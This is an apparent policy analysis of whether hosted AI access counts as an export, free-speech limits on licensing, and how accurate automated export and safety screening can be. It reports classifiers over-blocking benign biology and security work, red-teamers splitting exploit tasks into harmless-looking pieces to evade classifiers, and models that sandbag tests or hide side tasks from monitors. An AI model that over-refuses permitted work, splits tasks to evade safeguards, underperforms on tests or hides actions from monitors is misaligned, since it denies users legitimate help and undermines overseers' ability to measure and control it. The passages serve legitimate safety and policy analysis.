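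Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and version 5.2 of both on 9 November. No export order against any of the four models has become public. A narrower confidential letter could have escaped notice, but the company could not have hidden another worldwide shutdown. All four came out after the White House and the developers agreed on their unpublished review procedure in August. Customers still cannot tell what would make the administration withdraw a model they already use.

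## Whether access to a hosted model is legally an export

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) allow the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to require a licence for exports, re-exports and transfers. If answering a question from someone in Toronto is none of these, neither a compute threshold for models nor an "is informed" letter restricts her use of a hosted model. BIS also could not make nationality checks or safety classifiers a licence condition, because the developer would not need a licence. The same legal doubt therefore affects fixed boundaries, case-by-case review and compulsory screening whenever a model's weights stay on an American server. China's October draft avoids this doubt by expressly excluding hosted access.

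The 2018 Act also covers some activities of Americans even when they export nothing, and the regulations restrict their support for foreign missiles and weapons of mass destruction. Commerce could presumably use that power against a developer that knew its model was helping to design a missile. It would be hard to use that power to restrict a whole model, since very few customers are working on such weapons.

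### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines "export" in two ways that matter here. The first is "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", in any manner. The second is a deemed export, the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. A release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when someone shares either with a foreign person in speech or writing.

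If a hospital pharmacist in Toronto asks Fable to check a spreadsheet and the model runs on a server in Virginia, the weights stay on the server. She receives only text and sees neither the weights nor any source code. The text leaves the United States, so it is a transmission. But the EAR covers information only if it is "technology", meaning information necessary to develop, produce or use some item, and a corrected spreadsheet doesn't meet that definition.

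The pharmacist's password doesn't change this, because it opens a chat window rather than the file that contains the model's weights. A person who knowingly gives a foreigner the password to controlled technology needs the same permission as for handing over the technology itself, and that rule could apply to an engineer whose password opens the weights file.

BIS reached similar conclusions about older online services, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) recounts. In 2009 it advised that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of data that a customer produces with it and sends abroad. In 2011 it added that such a company does not need deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff who can reach customers' data. The 2014 opinion, which addresses the service most like a chatbot, concluded that customers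 who use a program online "without downloading it" have not received an export of the software. Online software companies relied on this conclusion as they grew.

These opinions depended on particular facts, and BIS never meant them to cover every kind of cloud service. Applied to AI, they and the regulations suggest the following:

| What happens | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| A developer sends a copy of its weights to Toronto | Yes, a transmission abroad |
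| A foreign engineer in California works directly with the weights | Probably, as a deemed export |
| A foreign student in Ohio receives object code, the form of a program that machines run | No |
| A customer abroad uses ordinary software online without downloading it | No, according to the 2014 opinion |
| A model sends a customer abroad controlled design data for a radar | Probably, because the answer is itself technology |
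| A model sends a customer abroad an ordinary answer | Disputed since June 2026 |

### Commerce's best argument

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, cautiously defended the June order against Anthropic. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he found "at least a facially plausible legal framework" for it. He was writing three days after the order and a day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to infer the order's legal basis.

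Rozenshtein considers three things that Commerce might be trying to control. The weights fit the law best, but customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Dangerous answers might also qualify if they contain information necessary to develop or use something the EAR covers, such as software for cyberattacks. But he thinks it "far from clear" that using a model remotely is an export. He argues that to justify cutting off every foreign user, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. His word "plausible" therefore supports controls on some answers better than it supports the order Commerce issued.

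A Harvard Law Review piece predicts that Commerce will rely on distillation to argue that access to a hosted model is an export. A customer can send a model very many questions and train a rival model on the replies, so on this view the provider transfers its technology a little at a time. The phrase "visual or other inspection" in the regulations gives this view some support, since systematic questioning is arguably a way of inspecting a model.

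The technical premise is sound, as DeepSeek showed by distilling its own R1 model into smaller ones. Anthropic would also find it awkward to dismiss the danger in court, because it has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign labs extract its models' abilities through distillation.

But DeepSeek used hundreds of thousands of answers, so we can learn little from its case about a pharmacist who wants twenty. The case could support a licence requirement for customers who send questions in bulk, or a limit on how many questions anyone may ask. Even a successful copier doesn't obtain the original weights or learn how the developer trained them. Some members of Congress want to deal with copying separately. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports on an October proposal for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to help companies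 defend against it.

### The reply from Harvard Law Review

The Harvard Law Review essay answers the distillation argument with BIS's rules. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. A foreign visitor who walks past a jet engine in a factory has not received the technology for making it, even if a brilliant engineer might have worked some of it out. Similarly, a customer who could distil a model but only asks it about spreadsheets has at most potential access to its technology.

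The essay also compares hosted access to object code. BIS leaves object code out of its definition of a deemed export, even though an expert can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct source code from it. The essay argues that if the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not make hosted access one.

This comparison helps a foreign student in Ohio more than the pharmacist in Toronto, because sending object code out of the country is still an export. The pharmacist can argue more simply that Anthropic sent her no part of the model. Commerce could also reply that distillation is easier than reconstructing a program, since a customer can automate the questions. But BIS did not make the exclusion depend on how hard the reconstruction is.

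The comparison also raises a question about weights, which, like object code, run on a machine and mean almost nothing to a human reader. If a court put them in the same category as object code, even giving them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco would not be a deemed export. Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay both treat weights as technology, as BIS did in its former control-list entry for them. Since that entry was repealed, the list no longer settles whether weights are technology.

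The Harvard essay also suggests that Anthropic could invoke the exclusion for published software, because so many people could use the models. This argument seems much weaker, since the public could use Fable but nobody outside the company could copy it or pass it on.

On the main point, the essay's reading fits the regulations and BIS's past practice better than Commerce's does. Judges sometimes defer to an agency's reasonable reading of its own ambiguous rules, but in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) the Supreme Court warned against deferring to a new reading that takes companies by surprise. Software companies had relied on the 2014 opinion for twelve years.

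### Other legal grounds

Commerce could avoid the argument about release by treating each answer as a separate piece of technology, since the customer plainly receives the answer. Rozenshtein has raised this possibility. Harvard Law Review objects that the June letter named the two models, not their answers, and did not identify any controlled item the answers would help make. Most answers did not exist yet, so a ban on all of them would again be a ban on potential access.

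The letter's two stated grounds have similar difficulties. The first was the power in the 2018 Act to impose interim controls on emerging technology. That power lets Commerce control a technology but doesn't settle whether using it remotely is an export. The second was a rule on military-intelligence users from certain countries, which is hard to apply to a pharmacist in Canada. The letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

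Putting the models on the control list would not have helped much either. A list entry only identifies an item, and the controls apply only if someone exports it. The weights of a hosted model don't leave the country.

The Treasury Department's sanctions powers are broader than Commerce's. They come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers many kinds of dealings with foreigners, and Treasury already uses them to restrict some cloud services for Russia. But the law's Berman Amendment stops the president from using it to block "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers may well qualify. An existing emergency order on communications technology is also a poor fit, because its purpose is to keep risky foreign products out of the United States. Treasury has no equivalent of an "is informed" letter either. Commerce can't simply use Treasury's powers, because the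 two departments act under different statutes.

### Answers that are themselves controlled

Even if access to a hosted model is not itself an export, a particular answer from the model can be. A missile guidance design from a chatbot is as useful to a foreign army as one from a stolen document. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law controls technical information whether a person or a machine wrote it.

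The Law Reform Institute, whose researchers wrote the article, tested models from four leading American developers. It worked with an expert on the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for military technology. The testers asked straightforward questions about several categories of weapons and other defence equipment and did not try to get past any safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably be controlled in at least one category.

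The testers did not build anything to check whether the information was correct, and they kept the categories secret to avoid guiding others. Their results show that models can produce controlled information, but not how often they do so or how much it would help a weapons programme. For example, a plausible radar design with one wrong number might waste an enemy's time instead of helping.

Just Security treats the developer as the exporter, at least when it also runs the model, because the developer decides who gets access and what safeguards to use. The developer could still face a civil penalty if a user tricked the model. Under BIS's 2009 opinion, a company that rents out computing power is not responsible for what its customers export. That seems to conflict with treating the developer as the exporter, but the opinion concerns a company that supplies only the machines, whereas an AI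 developer supplies the system that writes the answer.

A model's output can be subject to export controls even if the model learned mostly from public material. The exclusion for published information covers a passage that the model repeats from a public website, but it may not cover a new design that the model assembles from fifty websites. Sending that design to one customer does not publish it. The corresponding ITAR exclusion is narrower because it recognises only certain channels, such as bookshops and libraries.

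Complying would require a difficult decision about almost every technical answer. An expert may need hours to classify one document, and the result also depends on who receives it. For example, the same information might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export for a South African in the United States, and be prohibited for a Russian in Russia. A model would have to make this decision in seconds, and its user may have lied about where she lives. The developer could refuse to discuss aerospace or advanced manufacturing, but then American engineers would lose a useful tool while Chinese models still answered.

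The Law Reform Institute's researchers therefore want the government to concentrate on the most sensitive fields, accept that no filter will catch everything, and consider whether foreign models give the same information. For a laboratory's own foreign staff, who may use unreleased models with fewer safeguards, they recommend the methods that universities and defence companies already use, such as staff screening, training and logs of who asked what.

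This approach would allow the Chinese doctoral student in Ohio to use the model. Explaining to her why an ordinary water-plant valve controller freezes would probably not need a licence. If the model gave her a controlled radar design, that would be a deemed export to China.

### What the encryption cases decided

In the 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption software much like a weapon. Three people who wanted to share such software went to court, and the courts considered whether export licensing can violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

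Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written as a graduate student at Berkeley. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and nearby states, ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. It found that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion and applicants too few safeguards. But the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so the ruling is not a binding precedent. The government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing took place.

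Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law, obtained a more lasting decision. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, held that the First Amendment protects source code even though the code also has a practical function. The court did not strike down the export rules but sent the case back to the lower court. It accepted that judges should consider what encryption software can do when they weigh the government's interest in controlling it.

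Philip Karn, an engineer, had less success. The State Department let him export a printed book on cryptography but not a disk containing source code from the same book. A federal judge in Washington upheld that decision in 1996, reasoning that the government was regulating what the disk could do, not the ideas on it. The EAR still makes a similar distinction. It exempts encryption source code in a printed book outright, but exempts the same code in electronic form only on certain conditions.

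The Supreme Court did not decide any of the three cases. All three concerned source code, so they are much better precedents for a developer's training code than for its model weights.

### Weights, answers and free speech

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), written by researchers at two AI safety organisations, concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms "but not weights". It nevertheless treats limits on hosted access, or on releasing an open model, as an administrative prior restraint, which is a requirement to get official permission before speaking. American courts are especially suspicious of such requirements. One of the organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours strict limits on AI, so it had no reason to exaggerate the legal obstacle to them.

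For a hosted model, the model's answers probably matter more than its weights. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that the First Amendment protects those answers because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and because AI companies make editorial choices when they select training data and design safeguards. For the second point he relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court case about how social media companies choose what to display.

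Both arguments would face difficulties against an export order. The Supreme Court has held that foreign organisations abroad do not have First Amendment rights, so the claim would have to come from the developer, an American user or perhaps a foreigner living in the United States. The June order did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans, who lost access only because the company could not identify them. Commerce would attribute that to Anthropic's sign-up system. American users could reply that officials must have known the order would cut them off.

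A court might treat a compute threshold as a rule about technology, because it applies regardless of what a model writes. An order based on a model's answers about software flaws looks more like a rule about content, which American courts examine much more strictly. This gives the government a constitutional reason to prefer fixed boundaries, even though an order based on dangerous answers may target the real risk more directly.

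In October 2026, Vagle proposed building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights. Congress could do this without waiting for the courts to settle these questions. The Supreme Court set out the classic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. A censor had to decide quickly, and if he wanted to stop a film, he had to go to court himself and prove his case. The judge then had to rule promptly.

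A licensing system for AI models that followed the *Freedman* rules would have much shorter deadlines than the one BIS runs, and would not leave appeals to the bureau's own head. Under those rules, Commerce would have had to bring its evidence about Fable to a judge within days, in a closed hearing if necessary. Courts don't require all of these safeguards for licensing rules that apply regardless of content, so the government might not need the full set for a compute threshold. The safeguards would also slow officials down in an emergency, unless the law let them impose a short temporary restriction first.

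### The courts and Congress

No court is known to have ruled on whether hosted access is an export. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government in Washington on 23 June 2026. According to Harvard Law Review, the complaint disputes that access to a hosted model is a release and argues that the models' answers are informational materials. Commerce withdrew its order a week later, which probably left the court little to decide. The company could argue that the dispute is not over, because Commerce reserved the right to impose the requirement again.

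Others may struggle to bring a case. The 2018 Act exempts export decisions from the law people usually use to challenge federal agencies, so a plaintiff generally has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A developer is the obvious plaintiff, but it may prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did. Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, asked who outside the laboratories would have standing to sue, meaning a personal stake that a court would recognise.

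Congress could settle the statutory question with the Remote Access Security Act. The House first passed a version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Republican congressman Mike Lawler reintroduced it in April 2025, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. As of 30 July, a bipartisan companion bill was still waiting for a Senate vote, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). Freshfields thought Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill.

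The *Remote Access Security Act* (Congressional Record, 2026) would add "remote access" to the activities that BIS can license. The term covers a foreign person's use of an item through a network from a different location. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Use of a model hosted on an American server seems to fit this definition, whether the user is a pharmacist in Toronto or a foreign student in Ohio. The bill itself imposes no controls, so BIS would still have to choose between a threshold, individual decisions and compulsory screening.

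The bill's supporters mostly had chips in mind. Lawler told the House that existing controls "do not apply to remote access of items", and Senator Dave McCormick has said that BIS has no authority to require a licence when foreigners train models on rented American chips. These remarks count against Commerce's position in June, since Congress would have little need to grant a power that BIS already had. But they are weak evidence of what a law passed in 2018 means, and legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt. Office of Senator McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) makes the milder claim that the 2018 Act does not "explicitly address" remote access.

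BIS addressed rented chips without waiting for the bill. Its November 2026 rule controls the chips themselves, which have to be physically shipped. The same approach could cover a model running on exported chips in a foreign data centre, but not one running on chips in Virginia.

The Senate's version may do less to control hosted models than the House's. Latham & Watkins reports that the Senate version specifically mentions using controlled items to train models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or abusive surveillance. Querying a finished model is not training one, unless the user is collecting the answers for distillation. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* also describes the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure as too narrow. If Congress wants BIS to control hosted models, it could remove the doubt by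 naming them in the bill.

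## Whether automated screening is accurate enough to decide

If Congress gives BIS clear power over hosted models, the bureau could let developers serve foreign customers on condition that software screens them. Officials would first need to know how often the software is wrong and what happens to the people it misjudges. The software can miss an export the government wants to stop, or flag one the government would allow.

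### Projects, products and names

University compliance officers read descriptions of research projects and decide which ones might need an export licence. In 2025 Alotaibi, Lisitsa and colleagues, in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Export Control Screening*, tested whether language models could do this first check. They collected 50 descriptions from a British research funder's website, and a compliance officer at the University of Liverpool judged whether each project was subject to export control. The researchers treated the officer's answers as correct. They then tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 in stages:

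1. The model saw only the project description.
2. It also received the UK's control list.
3. The researchers compared its answers with the officer's and sorted the disagreements.
4. They asked it to reconsider the answers it had got wrong.
5. They gave it a series of yes-or-no questions based on the university's own procedure, such as whether anything would leave the country and whether an exemption applied.

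| Model and stage | Answers that were right | Controlled projects it caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first stage | 73% | 83% | 59% |
| GPT-4o, last stage | 86% | 88% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3, first stage | 70% | 87% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3, last stage | 84% | 94% | 71% |

The percentages from the last stage are consistent with a test on 43 projects, 16 of them controlled, which suggests that the researchers left out seven the officer found ambiguous. If so, GPT-4o missed two controlled projects and wrongly flagged four others, while Llama missed one and wrongly flagged six, so their overall scores differ by a single project. Most of the study's more than 1,400 outputs came from asking about the same projects again in different words.

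Giving the models the control list hardly changed their accuracy. When the researchers asked them to reconsider answers already known to be wrong, GPT-4o corrected 4 of its 11 errors and Llama corrected none. Even GPT-4o's result overstates how well this would work in practice, because a compliance office wouldn't know which answers were wrong, and a model asked to reconsider every answer may also change some correct ones. The yes-or-no questions helped most, but the officer whose answers counted as correct had also helped refine those questions.

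GPT-4o's reported confidence on the ambiguous projects ranged from 82 to 92 per cent. Alotaibi and colleagues treat this consistency as a strength, but a compliance office would want the model's confidence to be low when the office's own expert is unsure, so that somebody takes a closer look.

They also added a foreign partner to a project that both models had cleared. Both still cleared it when the partner was the University of Amsterdam, but classified it as subject to export controls when the partner was King Saud University in Saudi Arabia. Destination can legitimately matter in export law, but the models also started to describe the technology itself as dual-use, and whether a technology is dual-use doesn't depend on the partner.

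Both models are now old, so the study is a better guide to the kinds of mistakes to look for than to how often current models make them. In 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on assigning American control-list numbers. IAPS's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* reports that the model recognised an Nvidia circuit board from a photograph alone and combined definitions from different parts of the regulations. But the researchers asked only a few example questions, some containing hints, and did not calculate an error rate.

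IAPS argues that no errors are acceptable in this work and that checking a classification takes as much effort as making one. The software would therefore save labour only if it were at least as reliable as a licensing officer. That is a lower standard than zero errors, since officers presumably make mistakes too. IAPS wants BIS to run a pilot with real manufacturers' data sheets and unusual items, which would show whether current models meet the lower standard.

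Results on customs codes are a reason not to assume that automated screening is accurate enough to decide. *ATLAS* (Yuvraj and Devarakonda, 2025) tested models on the ten-digit codes that determine import duty. The paper's own specially trained model got 40 per cent of them completely right, 15 percentage points more than OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking. Customs codes are separate from the control list, but both tasks involve matching a product to a long and technical legal text. PNNL, an American national laboratory, is building a control-list tool that keeps a person in the process, according to its *Assisted Export Control Compliance (AECC)*.

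Checking names is a simpler task, and the reported figures are much better. Ansel, in *Case Study*, describes software that reviewed more than 62,000 possible matches with restricted-party lists. He reports 99 per cent accuracy, with a person needed in under 1 per cent of cases. Ansel works for the company that makes the software, and his accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the number of true matches. If 99 per cent of the alerts were false, as could easily happen with common names, a program that dismissed every alert would be 99 per cent accurate but miss every true match.

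### Fable 5's safety margin

When a safety classifier on Anthropic's Fable 5 triggers, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions at launch.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic trained the classifiers to recognise four kinds of request:

| Kind of request | Examples | Intended result at launch |
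|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of a water plant | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing the security of industrial controls | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, studying logs | Allow |

The doctoral student in Ohio who asks why a valve controller freezes is probably debugging, which is benign. But if she asks which readings make it freeze, the classifier may classify her question as a security test of industrial controls and block it. Anthropic acknowledges that in high-risk work, legitimate and harmful requests differ in who is asking and with whose permission. The classifier can't determine either from the code she pastes in.

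Anthropic deliberately makes the classifiers block some requests that it believes are harmless. It calls these the "safety margin", and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A larger margin catches more disguised attacks. It also limits the damage from a minor jailbreak, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier only gets answers to requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic classes Amazon's finding of June 2026 as a minor jailbreak of this kind.

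Security researchers soon complained that the safeguards blocked harmless requests. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM as saying that Fable refused even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", and reports another expert's complaint that asking for secure code triggered the safeguards. The rate can be much higher than the 5 per cent average for people in a few professions. It was close to 100 per cent for biologists, because Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked.

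The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends this choice in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that the practical alternative to losing Fable for 5 per cent of the time was not having it at all. He still wants Anthropic to reduce the interruptions to 1 per cent and then to 0.1 per cent. His defence works best for someone who wants help with spreadsheets and occasionally mentions a virus. It is weaker for a virologist who paid for access to a better model and still got the old one.

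The classifier that Anthropic retrained during the June shutdown blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic says the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often. The engineers knew about Amazon's technique when they trained the classifier, so officials can't infer from the 99 per cent figure how it would handle a technique that nobody has reported yet.

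Anthropic has since narrowed the margin. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier blocks, described harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, Fable then passed about 85 per cent fewer biology requests to a weaker model. People could ask Fable about their blood tests again, but requests for professional drug research still went to the weaker model.

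Fable 5.1, released in September, interrupts cybersecurity work about 60 per cent less often per session in Anthropic's coding tool, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of that reduction comes from a change of policy, because Anthropic now permits some requests that used to trigger the classifier. The public can use the model to find flaws in source code, though not to write exploits for them. The 60 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how much better the classifier has become at telling attackers from defenders.

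Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model describes two stages of screening. First, a small program called a probe monitors the model's internal activity and flags conversations that appear related to cybersecurity. The probe uses little enough computation to run on all traffic. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the system combines both results to decide whether to block. In Anthropic's own test, the classifiers caught essentially every harmful example. This is reassuring, but a test with almost no failures reveals little about which attacks still get through.

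Outside testers at Trajectory Labs, working under contract, spent about 74 hours looking for such attacks. They sent over 6,500 requests but did not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, they split a forbidden task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, but only after a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well on their own.

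Even so, an in-product classifier that checks one harmless-looking piece at a time can't detect the overall plan, particularly if the user spreads the pieces over several accounts or companies. A licensing officer who asks what the whole project is for has a better chance, provided the applicant answers truthfully.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Since no classifier stops everything, officials need a way to decide which failures justify restricting a model. The draft scale from Anthropic and its partners scores each jailbreak on four measures:

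| Measure | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialists months | It is already public |

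The sum gives a level from 0 ("informational") to 4 ("critical"), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak stays at level 0 however easy it is to find. Assessors can raise the calculated level, for instance when no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover the flaw before anyone else could, it would have scored well above zero. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

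BIS could attach consequences to such a scale, perhaps requiring a patch within a week at level 2 and an immediate suspension at level 4. Developers would then know in advance what might make them lose their foreign customers. Anthropic did not know this in June. But the score depends heavily on what other tools can do. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could match what Fable had done for Amazon's researchers, the finding belonged at level 0. The draft doesn't settle who would decide if officials disagreed.

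### Checking nationality

Woodward and Rogoyski point out that nationality is especially hard to check for foreigners working legally in the United States. A user's internet address can suggest that she is in Chicago, but it doesn't show whether she is American.

To apply the June order precisely, Anthropic would have had to separate foreign persons from US citizens, permanent residents and protected groups such as refugees. Checking passports would not have been enough, because a Chinese passport holder with permanent residency is allowed to use the model and many Americans have no passport. The company would have needed to accept several kinds of document, detect forgeries and recheck people whose status changed.

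Business customers would have to do some of the screening themselves. If an insurer in Chicago builds a claims assistant on the model, Anthropic knows the insurer but not the employees who type the questions. The insurer would have to check them and keep records that Anthropic or BIS could inspect. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, as Mayer Brown notes, so the company would have needed similar checks on its engineers.

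After the first check, the software has to confirm that the same person is still using the account. CSIS's *Digitizing Export Controls* suggests face, voice or thumbprint recognition, and says manufacturers could keep this data on the exported machine to satisfy foreign privacy laws. It cites a bank that lets customers log in by voice, but this example is less reassuring now that software can copy voices well. These methods also don't stop an authorised user from entering questions for someone else.

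Screening that wrongly rejected one in a thousand legitimate users would lock 100,000 people out of a service with 100 million. With only a few hundred organisations, staff can review doubtful cases individually. Anthropic vets the users of Mythos 5.1, which so far include only American organisations. But nationality doesn't show whether someone intends harm, so even a perfect nationality check would block harmless Canadians and admit American saboteurs.

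### One prohibited request in 100,000

A screen can be right 99 per cent of the time and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. Suppose a hosted model receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are prohibited. The screen catches 99 per cent of the prohibited requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

| | Prohibited | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 99,999 | 100,098 |
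| Not flagged | 1 | 9,899,901 | 9,899,902 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Only about one flag in a thousand is correct, even though the screen wrongly flags just 1 per cent of permitted requests. Permitted requests are so common that these errors far outnumber all the prohibited requests.

Whether the software should refuse flagged requests automatically depends on how much a refusal harms the user. If a weaker model answers instead, the screen stops 99 dangerous requests and gives almost 100,000 innocent people a somewhat worse answer, a trade-off many governments would accept. If the company closes the account or reports the user to BIS, it does this to about a thousand innocent people for every guilty one.

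Human review of all 100,098 flags would take more than 8,300 hours at five minutes each. If the 10 million requests arrive in a day, the company would need about 1,200 reviewers. Only one flag in a thousand would be a real case, so the reviewers might well stop paying attention.

If a second screen had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would cut the flagged requests to about 1,000 false alarms and 98 real cases, which about 13 reviewers could handle. In practice, two classifiers often get the same requests wrong, especially if one company trained both on similar examples, so the reduction would be smaller.

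*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, describes a system in which Claude judges the safety of each conversation straight after it responds. On Fable 5, at the same false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the system flags 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. If it did as well on the 100 prohibited requests above, it would find 78 of them, or 94 if all were high-priority, and still raise about 100,000 false alarms.

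The comparison is only rough. Zhang and colleagues count conversations, not requests, and they measure against another classifier, so the figures leave out harm that both systems miss. The assessment also comes too late to stop the answer being assessed. However, Claude gives each flag a priority score and a one-sentence reason, so reviewers can start with the worst cases. Anthropic says this method has uncovered large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed.

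Reviewers can also look for repeated flags. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, an ordinary customer would almost never get ten flags in twenty requests, whereas someone trying one jailbreak after another easily could. A security engineer might too, so the company would need to know her job before drawing a conclusion.

The same screen is much more useful on a smaller group with a higher share of prohibited requests. If the 100 prohibited requests come from companies under suspicion that send only 10,000 requests between them, the screen raises 99 true flags and 99 false ones. Officials can identify such a group by investigating customers first, so automated screening and case-by-case review work better together than either does alone.

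### What tests of a model can show

A capability evaluation requires officials to judge an entire model, usually before the public has used it. The Commerce Department's testing body (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute have had unusually good access. Anthropic reports that it gave their testers versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with documents on how the safeguards work. The testers can therefore measure what a model can do and, separately, how well the safeguards prevent it.

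A model's success on a test is strong evidence that it has the ability being tested. According to the September system card, Mythos 5.1 without safeguards wrote complete exploits for flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts. Each exploit had to read and copy a secret, so code that merely looked plausible would have failed. But the test left out some of Firefox's usual defences, so the result doesn't show that the model could take over a real user's computer 98 per cent of the time.

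A model's failure on a test is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may not have found it in a week when a criminal group will have a year. Anthropic called evaluations of dangerous capabilities "inherently challenging" when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

Some test results are too inconclusive to settle a question about risk. A version of Mythos 5.1 trained without safeguards scored within the range for a higher risk tier on a test of running online influence campaigns. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy to distinguish between strong models and used simulated people instead of real ones. A company can leave such a question open and release the model with precautions, but an official deciding a licence application has to approve or refuse it.

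There are also signs that models recognise tests, which makes accurate screening harder. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than Mythos 5 to justify its actions by reasoning that it is in a simulation or an evaluation, which implies that Mythos 5 sometimes did so. A model that thinks it is being tested may take risks it would otherwise avoid, so the test overstates the danger. It may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a model can exploit 60 per cent of a set of flaws but deliberately fails whenever it recognises a test, which happens half the time. The testers will measure 30 per cent, and they can't correct the figure unless they know how often the model recognised the test.

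A model that recognizes a test can fail it on purpose, but it can't fake a working exploit. Test recognition therefore undermines reassuring results the most, and officials would rely on those results to approve a model for export.

Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside the company found no sandbagging. But the system card rates the model among the best Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Testers can make evaluations look more like ordinary work and examine the model's internal activity as well as its answers, which Anthropic has begun to do. Officials could also treat a clean result as provisional and compare it with what users manage to do after release.

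### Who answers for a mistake

Most of the current and former officials CSIS interviewed thought that licensing agencies lacked the staff and technical skill to analyse data from large numbers of exported products. Interviewees in government and industry preferred to have the manufacturer study the data and report anything unusual to the government, which would then decide what to do. CSIS asks who would build the algorithm, measure its accuracy and monitor its performance.

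This division makes sense for a machine tool that cuts an unexpected part once a year. A hosted model may have to answer in seconds, so the screening software has already acted by the time an official hears about the request. The government could still be responsible for setting the policy and the acceptable error rates, and the company for meeting them. That would require someone other than the company to test the screen regularly with examples the company hadn't seen.

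CSIS also suggests that built-in controls could protect exporters from liability. If that protection depended on passing those tests and reporting failures promptly, a company would have a reason to look for its own mistakes.

Anthropic is moving part of the screening work to its customers. Under a system for large businesses that it began to introduce in autumn 2026, the customer keeps the records and, by default, carries out any human review. This protects the secrets of a customer such as a bank and works well against a dishonest employee. It is much less useful if the customer is itself a front for a sanctioned weapons programme, because it would be reviewing the evidence against itself.

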